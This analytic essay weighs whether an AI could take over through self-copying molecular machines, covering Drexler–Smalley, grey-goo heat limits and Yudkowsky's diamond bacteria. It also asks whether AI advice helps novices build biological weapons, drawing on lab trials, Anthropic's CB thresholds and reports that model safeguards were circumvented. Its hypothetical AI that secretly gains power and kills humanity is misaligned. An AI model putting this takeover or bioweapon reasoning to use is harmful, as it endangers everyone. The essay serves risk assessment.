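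Molecular machines are fast because they are small. An arm a millionth as long as a full-sized one, moving at the same speed, completes each movement in a millionth of the time. A factory full of such arms could therefore process its own weight in material a million times as often as a full-sized factory.

Heat is the obvious difficulty, because at room temperature every part of a machine vibrates. If a spring of stiffness k_s holds a part in place, the part typically strays from its position by

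x = √(k_B T / k_s).

For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this is about 0.02 nanometres, an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times less stiff would stray by 0.2 nanometres, more than that distance, and could easily put a molecule in the wrong place. Drexler's designs therefore use very stiff materials, and much of the later argument is about whether anyone can build with them.

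### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought that Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) introduces the letters in which the two men argued about it.

Smalley had two objections. The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that a machine would need many fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and because fingers are themselves made of atoms, there wouldn't be room for them all. The second, the sticky fingers problem, was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and the machine couldn't release it.

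Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, work without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins.

Smalley responded to the comparison by writing that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could never make anything that water would spoil, such as a crystal of silicon. A machine that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes and no swarms of roaming robots. Conveyors would bring the molecules together, and keeping other molecules away would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer could choose a different reaction.

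In the last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

By then Smalley was no longer giving an impossibility argument. A short list of reactions might be enough, since a factory needs only those that make its own parts. Neither man had experiments to show how long the list was. Smalley was also wrong about water, since chemists had found in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents containing hardly any. But Drexler's claim that his analysis had survived ten years of scrutiny is weaker than it sounds, because critics can find mistakes in a calculation but can't easily find what it leaves out that would go wrong in a laboratory.

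The physicist Richard Jones made a more modest criticism that I find harder to answer.

 

In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones points out that machines which work well at our scale work less and less well as they shrink. A microscopic submarine would move as if through an extremely thick liquid, be constantly battered by water molecules, and probably stick to the first surface it touched. Cells use these effects, for example by letting random motion carry molecules to where they are needed, whereas Drexler's rigid machines have to overcome them. Jones doesn't think the machines would break any law of physics, but considers Drexler's approach the least likely to deliver results.

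Drexler's factories could avoid some of this by working in a sealed vacuum, although their parts would still vibrate and might stick together. Yudkowsky's diamond bacteria would have a harder time, because they would have to take in raw materials from the open air and then operate in blood.

### What living cells prove

Life is the best evidence of what molecular machines can do. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that ribosomes can even build things that aren't made of protein. They make bone, for instance, by producing proteins that put the minerals in place. The supplement calls nature an "existence proof" and argues that biology sets only a lower bound on what is possible.

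Cells are molecular machines that can copy themselves outdoors, and some need little more than sunlight, air, water and a few minerals. But their existence doesn't prove that such a machine could be made of diamond or get past every human immune system. Those are the properties that make Yudkowsky's machines deadlier than bacteria, which already live all over us and mostly do no harm.

Sources disagree about whether anything could be much better than a cell. An answer on the forum page *Will nanotech biotech be what leads to AI doom* argues that cells already operate near the physical limits on energy efficiency and information storage, so not even a superintelligence could design anything vastly more capable. The book's supplement says organisms are nowhere near the limits of energy efficiency.

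Biology is close to physical limits at some tasks and far from them at others. A cell copies its DNA using at most about a hundred times the minimum energy set by Landauer's bound, which is far closer than any computer chip gets. But most crops store only about 1% of the energy in the sunlight that falls on them, while a good solar panel turns more than 20% into electricity. Evolution has to reach a design through a series of working intermediates, so engineers can find designs it missed. However, solar panels can't copy themselves, and nobody knows how much of their advantage would remain if they had to.

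A designer could use softer materials instead of diamond, but Muireall, commenting on titotal's essay about the subject, pointed out that this would lose most of the benefit. Without stiff parts, molecules arrive by drifting, each step works only some of the time, and the machine needs constant repair. Such a machine would be much closer to a living cell. The scenario would then involve engineered microbes and belong with biological weapons.

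### Calculation without experiment

The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing. A committee of the National Research Council, their research arm, responded with *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) and chose to also consider more ambitious systems like Drexler's.

The committee found that self-assembly already produces useful materials and simple devices, but that errors limit how complex the products can be. If each of n parts has a probability p of going in wrongly, the chance of a perfect product is

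(1 − p)^n.

If a product has ten million parts and assembly makes one error per million parts, only about one product in 22,000 would be perfect. At one error per billion, 99% would be perfect. Cells achieve roughly that accuracy when they copy DNA, but only because they check and correct the copy as they go, so a complex molecular factory would probably need error correction too.

The committee wrote that the arguments about Drexler's systems use accepted science but are difficult to evaluate, because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It wrote that the error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee therefore recommended funding researchers who could run experiments linked to the theory.

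It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators, cables that would carry cargo into orbit. The first satellite went up 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator. A machine that nobody can build yet may or may not be built later, even if the calculations about it are sound.

### The attempt to build with diamond

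The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s, tried to move from calculation to experiment. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) traces its history. The group planned to place carbon atoms on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally make a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

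Almost all of their published work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool designed to carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave them there. The pair bonded to the surface easily but stayed bonded to the tool, so pulling the tool away tended to remove the pair too. The better of two versions failed in four out of five simulations. Two tools that touched could also fuse and become useless. A later paper reported that a more advanced simulation of the better tool worked every time, which titotal found surprising.

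The only experimental team in the collaboration, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, never tested the tool. Moriarty had published a sceptical critique of the idea in 2004 before agreeing to help. The experiments used a microscope that scans a surface with an extremely sharp tip. After ten months on diamond, the team had only a few blurred images. On silicon, researchers can restore a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface, but diamond is so hard that they have to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Without clear images, nobody could have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team switched to silicon and made a molecular-scale switch that the tip could flip by force.

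By 2023, nobody in the project had placed even a few carbon atoms where they wanted them on diamond. Researchers elsewhere had been sliding atoms across surfaces since 1990, when IBM scientists spelled the company's name in xenon, and in 2003 a team moved selected silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. But Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used probe tips to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Techniques borrowed from biology had gone further. Scientists could fold DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team had used a DNA device against tumours in mice.

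titotal guessed that factories of Drexler's type were at least sixty years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Earlier forecasts had been far too optimistic. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected the technology by 2010 at the latest.

The sixty-year figure is a personal guess that assumes research continues at its 2023 pace. At that time, titotal said AI helped mainly by speeding up some coding and paperwork. AI systems can now design experiments more efficiently than human experts in at least one field, so the assumption seems unreliable. But better experimental design alone wouldn't have given Moriarty's team a sharper tip.

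### What a million superintelligences could do

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to titotal that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology within a few years, not how fast human research was moving. He added that if they needed ten years, they would probably have found a better way to take over before then.

Kokotajlo put the chance that a self-copying diamond factory is possible even in principle at about 80%, and titotal put it at no more than 10%. With any material allowed, both thought it at least 95% likely that something self-copying could outdo natural life, though titotal had no idea by how much. Kokotajlo guessed a 50% chance of seeing some kind of extremely powerful molecular factory, but only 5% that it would be made of diamond. He said that both his numbers and titotal's were little more than guesses.

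Yudkowsky also commented, about six weeks after the essay appeared. He had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid" because the word made people worry that nobody knows how to build diamond atom by atom. He now spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, meaning ones held together by strong chemical bonds. This makes the claim easier to defend but vaguer. Proteins also have strong bonds along their chains, so readers can't tell from the new phrase what the machines are made of or how anyone would make them.

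The practical disagreement was about what would hold a superintelligence back. It would have no shortage of clever ideas, so the limits would be computing power and experiments. The usual way of simulating chemical reactions takes time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. Simulating several hundred atoms is routine, but a machine of several tens of millions of atoms would be about 100,000 times as large and take 10^15 times as long. A designer wouldn't need to simulate the entire machine so accurately, since most of its parts only have to hold their shape. The reactions do need that accuracy, but the standard methods are approximations that someone has to check against experiments.

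Yudkowsky often points out that critics said the same about protein folding before AlphaFold. But AlphaFold had measured structures to learn from, and chemists have no comparable collection of reactions carried out by positioning molecules on diamond. *AGI Ruin* says that running a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive, so an AI would have to get it right largely from what it had learned elsewhere.

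titotal therefore expected experiments to be the bottleneck, especially for an AI working in secret. If it hired people to do them, they would work at human speed. If it wanted a fully automated laboratory, people would have to build one first. Kokotajlo answered that he wasn't assuming secrecy. With "an obedient human nation of servants", he thought, superintelligences could set up such a laboratory in a year or two. titotal asked why AIs with that much control over people would need nanotechnology at all.

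That objection seems right to me as far as takeover is concerned.

 

An AI that commands a nation already has most of what the machines were supposed to give it. Kokotajlo's version could still explain how AIs become much more powerful after gaining control, or how they finally do away with the people who work for them. But it doesn't explain how an AI that starts with just an internet connection takes control of the world, which Yudkowsky's story was meant to show.

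### Heat, speed and detection

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimates how quickly machines that could copy themselves outdoors would consume all life on Earth, an outcome often called "grey goo". If each machine copied itself every 100 seconds and nothing hindered them, it would take about two hours.

Several things would slow a takeover. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need almost a month to reach the other side of the world from a single starting point, though starting in several places would shorten this. They might also run short of elements that are scarce in living things. Freitas found that a lack of sulphur could make the designs of the time copy themselves up to 41 times more slowly.

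Waste heat is the tightest limit. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of machines would release about 100 million joules. Converting the world's living matter, around 5 × 10^15 kilograms, would then release

(5 × 10^15 kg) × (10^8 J/kg) = 5 × 10^23 joules.

The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. A rise of about 4°C would let it shed an extra 10^16 watts, roughly five hundred times the power that humanity uses. Getting rid of all the heat at that rate takes

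(5 × 10^23 J) / (10^16 W) = 5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 20 months. Freitas chose 4°C because climate scientists would notice such a change almost immediately. Machines that worked faster would heat the planet more and give themselves away sooner. They could finish in around two weeks if the surface reached the boiling point of water.

The result depends on the assumed energy per kilogram. Drexler calculated that nearly reversible processes might in theory release only a thousandth as much, which would let the machines finish in about 14 hours with the same 4°C of warming. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. As with reversible computers and encryption keys, the limit holds for every realistic machine anyone has described, but physics doesn't strictly require it.

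Heat would barely limit Yudkowsky's machines, because they don't have to consume the biosphere. A population large enough to reach eight billion people could be far too small to warm the planet. Machines that live on air and sunlight are limited more by how fast they can collect carbon and energy. Freitas estimated that machines the size of a bacterium would need nearly three hours to copy themselves, and ones a tenth as wide about a quarter of an hour. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes when they have plenty of food. These estimates allow a rapid spread, but they don't suggest that the machines would multiply much faster than life does.

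Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could catch every kind of outbreak he considered early enough for people to respond. That is less reassuring in an AI scenario, because somebody has to be watching for the machines, and the defences he had in mind use molecular machines as advanced as the attacker's. People wouldn't have those if only the AI had invented them. In their 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle accept that effective defences would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

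A catastrophe may not require machines that copy themselves outdoors. Since 2004 Drexler has favoured desktop factories, which stay in one place and receive power and prepared materials. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* calls it highly uncertain whether anyone could make tiny machines that consume the Earth's resources, and says they would have to be designed deliberately. But it warns that the factories could make new weapons easier to develop and let a very small manufacturing base produce them quickly and cheaply. A takeover that used such factories would still have to meet the first three requirements, but not the fourth.

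### How much of the scenario survives

How the five requirements fare on the scale from impossible to merely costly depends on what the machines are made of.

| Requirement | Engineered cells | Diamond-like machines |
|---|---|---|
| They can exist | Yes, as life shows | Unknown, though no known law forbids them |
| An AI can design them | Possible for single proteins; a wholly new organism is beyond present systems | Unknown, with few experiments to check a design against |
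| Someone can make the first one with present tools | Costly but possible for modified cells | Beyond the tools of 2023 |
| They copy themselves outdoors | Yes, many microbes do | Unknown |
| They spread quickly and unseen | Possible for some microbes, but killing everyone at once is unproven | Unknown; eating the biosphere this way is infeasible at realistic energy costs |

Nothing in the table is strictly impossible, so the scenario can't be ruled out. Its defenders cite the existence of life as proof that it could happen, but that supports only the first column. Most of the scenario's lethality comes from the second.

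An AI would also have to meet the requirements for diamond-like machines in a particular order and mostly in secret. Even Drexler expected coordinated engineering in several stages, with simple self-assembled machines helping to build better ones. Yudkowsky's story compresses those stages into ordering one batch of proteins and mixing them once. A superintelligence might be able to skip most of the intermediate experiments, but nobody has given a good reason to think that the necessary facts are already in the scientific literature. The version in which an AI does this secretly, within weeks and before it has any other power, therefore deserves very little weight. A slower version, in which AIs run laboratories openly for years, deserves considerably more, but by then people could already have lost control in other ways.

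### Whether the wider argument needs it

Yudkowsky and Soares now put less weight on this route. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells a story in which an AI gains power through stolen money, human helpers and an engineered disease, and exotic technology matters mainly later. In the online supplement, they still argue that molecular machines are possible.

Defenders say the general argument never depended on the example. Kokotajlo argued that Yudkowsky was an amateur guessing how to build nanotechnology, so the failure of his first guess is very little evidence about what a million superintelligences could do. People in the nineteenth century couldn't have explained how to build an aeroplane, but some could have correctly predicted heavier-than-air flight.

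This is reasonable, but it doesn't make the failure of an example irrelevant. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a superintelligence would have many ways to win or only a few. If there are many, perhaps half of the examples that people propose would turn out to be unworkable. If there are few, perhaps 90% would. On learning that one prominent example doesn't work, the reader should lower the probability of "many" from 50% to

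(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 36%.

The numbers are invented, and someone who expected amateur guesses to fail almost every time in either case would hardly change their mind. But then the example can't have been much evidence for the general claim.

Molecular machines also serve two purposes in Yudkowsky's story, and only one is easy to achieve by other means. They kill everyone, which another weapon might do too, and they give the AI its own industry. Without them, an AI that wanted to outlive humanity would need robots and full-sized factories, which are much harder to hide.

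## AI help with biological weapons

Biological weapons, unlike diamond-like machines, already exist, and some people know how to make them. AI might help someone make a weapon they couldn't have made otherwise, or help a capable team design one worse than any made before.

Both versions of the scenario require someone who wants to cause mass death, knows what to do, can obtain the materials, has the laboratory skill to do the work, and can produce enough of the biological agent and release it. AI advice helps most directly with knowledge, so the dispute is largely about whether lack of knowledge is what has been stopping people.

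### Whether any requirement is impossible

The pandemic of 1918 and 1919 killed perhaps fifty million people, so a pathogen can be deadly enough. Governments have shown that people can deliberately meet the other requirements. The United States had a biological weapons programme until 1969. The Soviet Union's programme was far larger, with tens of thousands of staff, and continued for almost twenty years after the country signed the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. Both countries made weapons in quantity and tested ways of releasing them.

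So physics doesn't rule out any of the requirements, although nobody has ever met all of them at once by deliberately starting a pandemic. Biology may also limit how bad a pandemic could be. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), which reposts a newsletter by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, describes a trade-off in which viruses are typically very lethal or very contagious, but not both. Jetelina thinks this is very hard to get around, though not impossible.

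That counts against extinction by a single pathogen, but much less against a catastrophe on Chin's scale. A disease that infected two billion people and killed one in 200 would kill ten million.

A sceptic therefore has to argue that the people who want to do this are unable to, not that it can't be done at all. How convincing that argument is depends on who those people are.

### What different actors lack

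| Actor | What it mostly lacks | What AI advice might change |
|---|---|---|
| A novice working alone | Knowledge, skill, materials and a laboratory | Knowledge, and perhaps how quickly skill comes |
| A small group with some scientific training | Specialist judgement, and experience of production and release | Access to something like a specialist's advice |
| A state programme | Little, for weapons already known | The speed of the work, and the design of new weapons |

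A group with scientific training can still fail to develop an effective biological weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, its own laboratories and members with science degrees, but its attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody. In 1995 it used a chemical weapon on the Tokyo underground instead and killed more than a dozen people. The chemical weapon substituted for the biological capability the cult lacked, but killed far fewer people than a catastrophe would.

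States already have the specialists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the 2026 threat assessment by American intelligence agencies, who judge that several states probably run active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic adds that frontier AI could speed these programmes up. A government has strong reasons not to release a contagious disease that would spread to its own people, but pathogens can escape from a laboratory by accident, so a state programme could still cause a catastrophe.

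It also matters whether the weapon is new. If somebody has made it before, the necessary facts are already published or known to a few specialists, and the question is how much of this knowledge an AI system can pass on. A new weapon depends on facts that nobody has measured, so someone would have to test any designs an AI suggested. Known weapons are therefore a concern with everybody, but new ones mostly with states and other well-funded teams.

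Much of the research is about novices, even though any one of them would probably fail. Suppose one person in ten million would use a biological weapon if they could make one. If 50,000 people could make one, the expected number who were both able and willing would be 0.005. If AI advice increased the number of capable people to five million, the expected number would be 0.5. These figures are invented, and they assume experts are as likely as anyone else to want mass death. But they illustrate how a modest change in what ordinary people can do might matter more than a large change in what experts can do.

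### Tacit knowledge as a barrier

Sceptics often reply that advice isn't enough, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. The best-known historical case for this is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on archives and on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that weapons programmes were slow and expensive, and that even heavy spending rarely achieved what governments expected. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and often behave unpredictably, so success depended on experience that scientists passed on by working together. Secrecy made this harder, because a hidden programme has to keep its teams apart and restrict what they tell each other.

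This history is good evidence that money and published science were not enough. It is a weaker reason to prune the scenario, because the Soviet programme had these troubles and still made weapons. The need for tacit knowledge made the work harder but not infeasible. The scientists in the book also had no software that could answer detailed questions about the published literature, so their experience may be a poor guide to what a similar team could do now.

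Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that people use the term for skills that have little in common. They write for SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks and helps to build tests of what AI models know about biology. They describe three kinds of tacit knowledge:

- Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down, but that often stays unwritten or hard to find.
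- Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily skill.
- Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members coordinate their expertise.

AI probably doesn't help equally with every kind of tacit knowledge. It seems to help most with weak tacit knowledge, because a model trained on enough papers, notes and forum posts can give a newcomer answers that would be hard to find by searching. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments. Manual skills, however, come from practice rather than text. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers communal knowledge the most important kind. An AI system might replace some of the conversation between colleagues, but not their lab work.

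Jia and colleagues think it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn and whether a dangerous outcome requires it. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual skills in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure reliably in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to diagnose a failure nobody has documented takes years, and they accept that this sort of judgement is a real barrier for novices. They object that sceptics lump the easy skills in with the hard ones, and so treat every skill as if it were as hard to learn as the hardest.

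As evidence that the easy skills are within reach, they note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students, some of them still at school, enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems. These numbers show that the skills aren't rare, but not that a loner could pick them up in secret, because most of these people learned from teachers in laboratories that somebody else had equipped. If anything, the numbers are a reason to worry about a graduate who has the basic skills but lacks an expert's judgement.

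The argument also assumes that misuse requires expert judgement, which outsiders can't easily check. Jia and colleagues state that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills. If they're right, the lack of expert judgement rules out very few scenarios. The detailed evidence either way would be dangerous to publish, so most readers have to decide how far to trust specialists, who disagree.

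### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A trial can at least measure how much AI helps beginners with practical work. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public one in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus, in this case a harmless one.

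A statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the companies' safeguards switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups could use a well-equipped laboratory in four-hour sessions, with no teacher or written procedures. They had to work out which materials to ask for, and could try each task as often as they liked.

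The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The trial couldn't have shown that AI doesn't help, though many people took it as proof of that. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They had planned the trial assuming much higher success rates, 19% without AI and 40% with it. Forecasters and subject experts had predicted 12% and 27%. The researchers, forecasters and experts had all expected beginners to do better than they did, with or without AI, which gives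 the sceptics some support.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one.

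The trial also provides some evidence about tacit knowledge. Experts had expected one of the more routine tasks to be hard without a mentor, but 55% of the internet group and 69% of the AI group succeeded at it. The difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. The internet group's result supports SecureBio's claim about basic skills, because those who succeeded taught themselves a practical skill in a few weeks without AI. However, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a movement by watching somebody do it.

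Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it was helping. Using AI more didn't predict success in the routine task, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what they were looking at. Some of them may have got much less out of the models than a practised user would.

### Tests without a laboratory

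AI makes a far bigger difference when the work is all on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with access to AI models as with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written problems, working alternately with and without AI. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, each either with AI or without it.

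Novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The comparison shows that a patient novice with AI can often get an expert-level answer, but not that the novice knows as much as an expert.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices sometimes limited the results. A novice may ask the wrong question, or reject a correct answer because they can't tell that it's correct.

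UK AISI found a similar effect on written plans. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan for a laboratory procedure, compared with people using the internet alone (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). At that ratio, a 10% success rate in the internet group would correspond to 34% in the AI group, and a 50% rate would correspond to 82%. The institute graded plans with a scoring guide and had laboratories try out some of them to validate the scores.

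The idea that AI helps people plan, but a lack of hands-on skill then stops them, doesn't fully reconcile these studies with the laboratory trial. It explains why few people succeeded in the laboratory, but not why AI made so little difference. Suppose that 10% of people can make a correct plan without AI and 40% can with it, and that one in ten of those with a correct plan then succeeds at the bench. Overall success would be 1% without AI and 4% with it. The practical step lowers both rates by the same factor, so people with AI would still be four times as likely to succeed.

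The trial's estimate was 1.4, and even the top of its range was 2.6. If the hands-on work had been equally hard for both groups, a fourfold advantage in planning should have produced a larger figure. Either the people who needed AI's help with planning were worse at practical work than those who could have planned without it, or AI helped much less with planning in the laboratory than in computer tests.

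### Where the novices went wrong

The participants' records suggest poor planning. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND project, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the three central tasks. That task required participants to make a choice on paper before starting the hands-on step.

Sixty of the 77 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and 12 went on to succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used an option that could have worked in their last attempt. The original count had credited 56 with the right choice, which made the hands-on step look like the main obstacle. But many participants had requested several options at once, with the right one among them, and then used the wrong one in the laboratory.

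| Outcome for the 60 participants | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| No workable choice before the hands-on step | 4 | 31 |
| Workable choice, but no success | 44 | 17 |
| Success | 12 | 12 |

On the first count, 44 of the 48 failures came after a correct choice, compared with only 17 on the second. The success rate at the hands-on step is therefore 21% (12 of 56) on the first count and 41% (12 of 29) on the second. A rate of 41% is high for people with almost no training and no teacher.

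Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as the most the rate could be, since people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench. Those who chose correctly may have been more careful workers. With only 29 people, the margin of error is large, from roughly 26% to 59%. The reanalysis also covers only one task in one group, so it doesn't measure how often people without AI made the same mistakes. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, which suggests that the models more likely failed to help with the choice than made it worse.

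Even so, the reanalysis seriously weakens the claim that the trial proved hands-on skill was the barrier. Many of these people failed at a stage that required no physical work, before their skill could matter, and the transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. SecureBio isn't neutral, since it had published its article on the myth of tacit knowledge nine days earlier, and Mak is an author of both the article and the reanalysis. But the new counts come from participants' notebooks, so they depend much less on opinion than an argument about which skills are easy.

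The two explanations have different implications for pruning, because a lack of practical skill would persist until people practised or somebody automated the work, while bad advice lasts only until a better model arrives. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and that they handle badly written questions, the kind beginners tend to ask, much better than 2025 models did. They expect that a new trial with more advanced models could find more uplift. That prediction is untested, but the 2025 result is already a poor basis for reassurance about the models of late 2026.

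### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI developers can't wait for an eight-week trial every time they release a model, so they set thresholds in advance and use quicker tests to judge whether a model has reached them. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, roughly one for known weapons and one for new ones.

A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic's test is whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

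| Model | Date | CB-1 (known weapons) | CB-2 (new weapons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Same safeguards policy as a precaution | Not reached |

The CB-1 entry for Mythos 5.2 is an inference; Anthropic did not announce that classification. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says only that the publicly available Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and that biomedical organisations can apply to use the less restricted Mythos.

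"Treated as reached" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says it is hard to be fully confident that a model passes CB-1, so the company assumes that it does and applies the matching safeguards. The test scores make that caution look sensible. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on virology questions that include images, while human experts averaged 0.22. But these tests measure knowledge and planning, and the laboratory trial showed that such scores can be poor predictors of what beginners achieve.

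The case against CB-2 rests mainly on expert judgement. Biologists who tried the model gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. The flaws Anthropic lists are weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, overconfidence and mistakes that take expertise to notice. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward, as did the novices in the laboratory.

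In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in a relevant field and three didn't. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. If AI can nearly close the gap between generalists and specialists on a defensive problem, it might do the same on an offensive one. However, only five teams took part, and none had to carry out its plan.

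Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion three weeks later, because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of that model's disqualifying weaknesses. In June, Anthropic had called its decision on the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors. So a model can fall below CB-2 and still give a state programme significant help.

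*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from another timed exercise, this one with November's model, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans probably wouldn't have worked.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2 but wants Anthropic to say what result would have put it above. Each model is a little better than the last, and he doubts that this method would give advance warning if somebody found a way round the models' remaining weaknesses. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September, also agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but criticises how the company reached it. The decision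 may have depended on fewer than ten experts, and Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the biological and chemical risks. Of the three experts who rated the model's help with chemical weapons, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero.

"Not reached" is therefore an inability argument that depends on the judgement of a few people. It could justify releasing Mythos 5.2 with certain safeguards, but not pruning the scenario.

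### Getting the advice and acting on it

Safeguards make it harder for an attacker to get help from a capable model, but how much harder has varied a lot. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from 2025, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. UK AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, although one model took experts 40 times as much effort as another released six months earlier. It also estimated that openly available models, which anyone can run without a company monitoring their use, were four to eight months behind the best private ones. If that gap persists, good safeguards on the leading models will delay access to a given level of advice by only months.

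According to Portside, Anthropic published five cases of people using Claude for work related to biological weapons, one of them possibly connected to a state or military research group. Anthropic banned the accounts. The cases suggest that some people do intend to use AI for this purpose, but they can't show how many attempts went unnoticed or how close any attempt came to producing a weapon.

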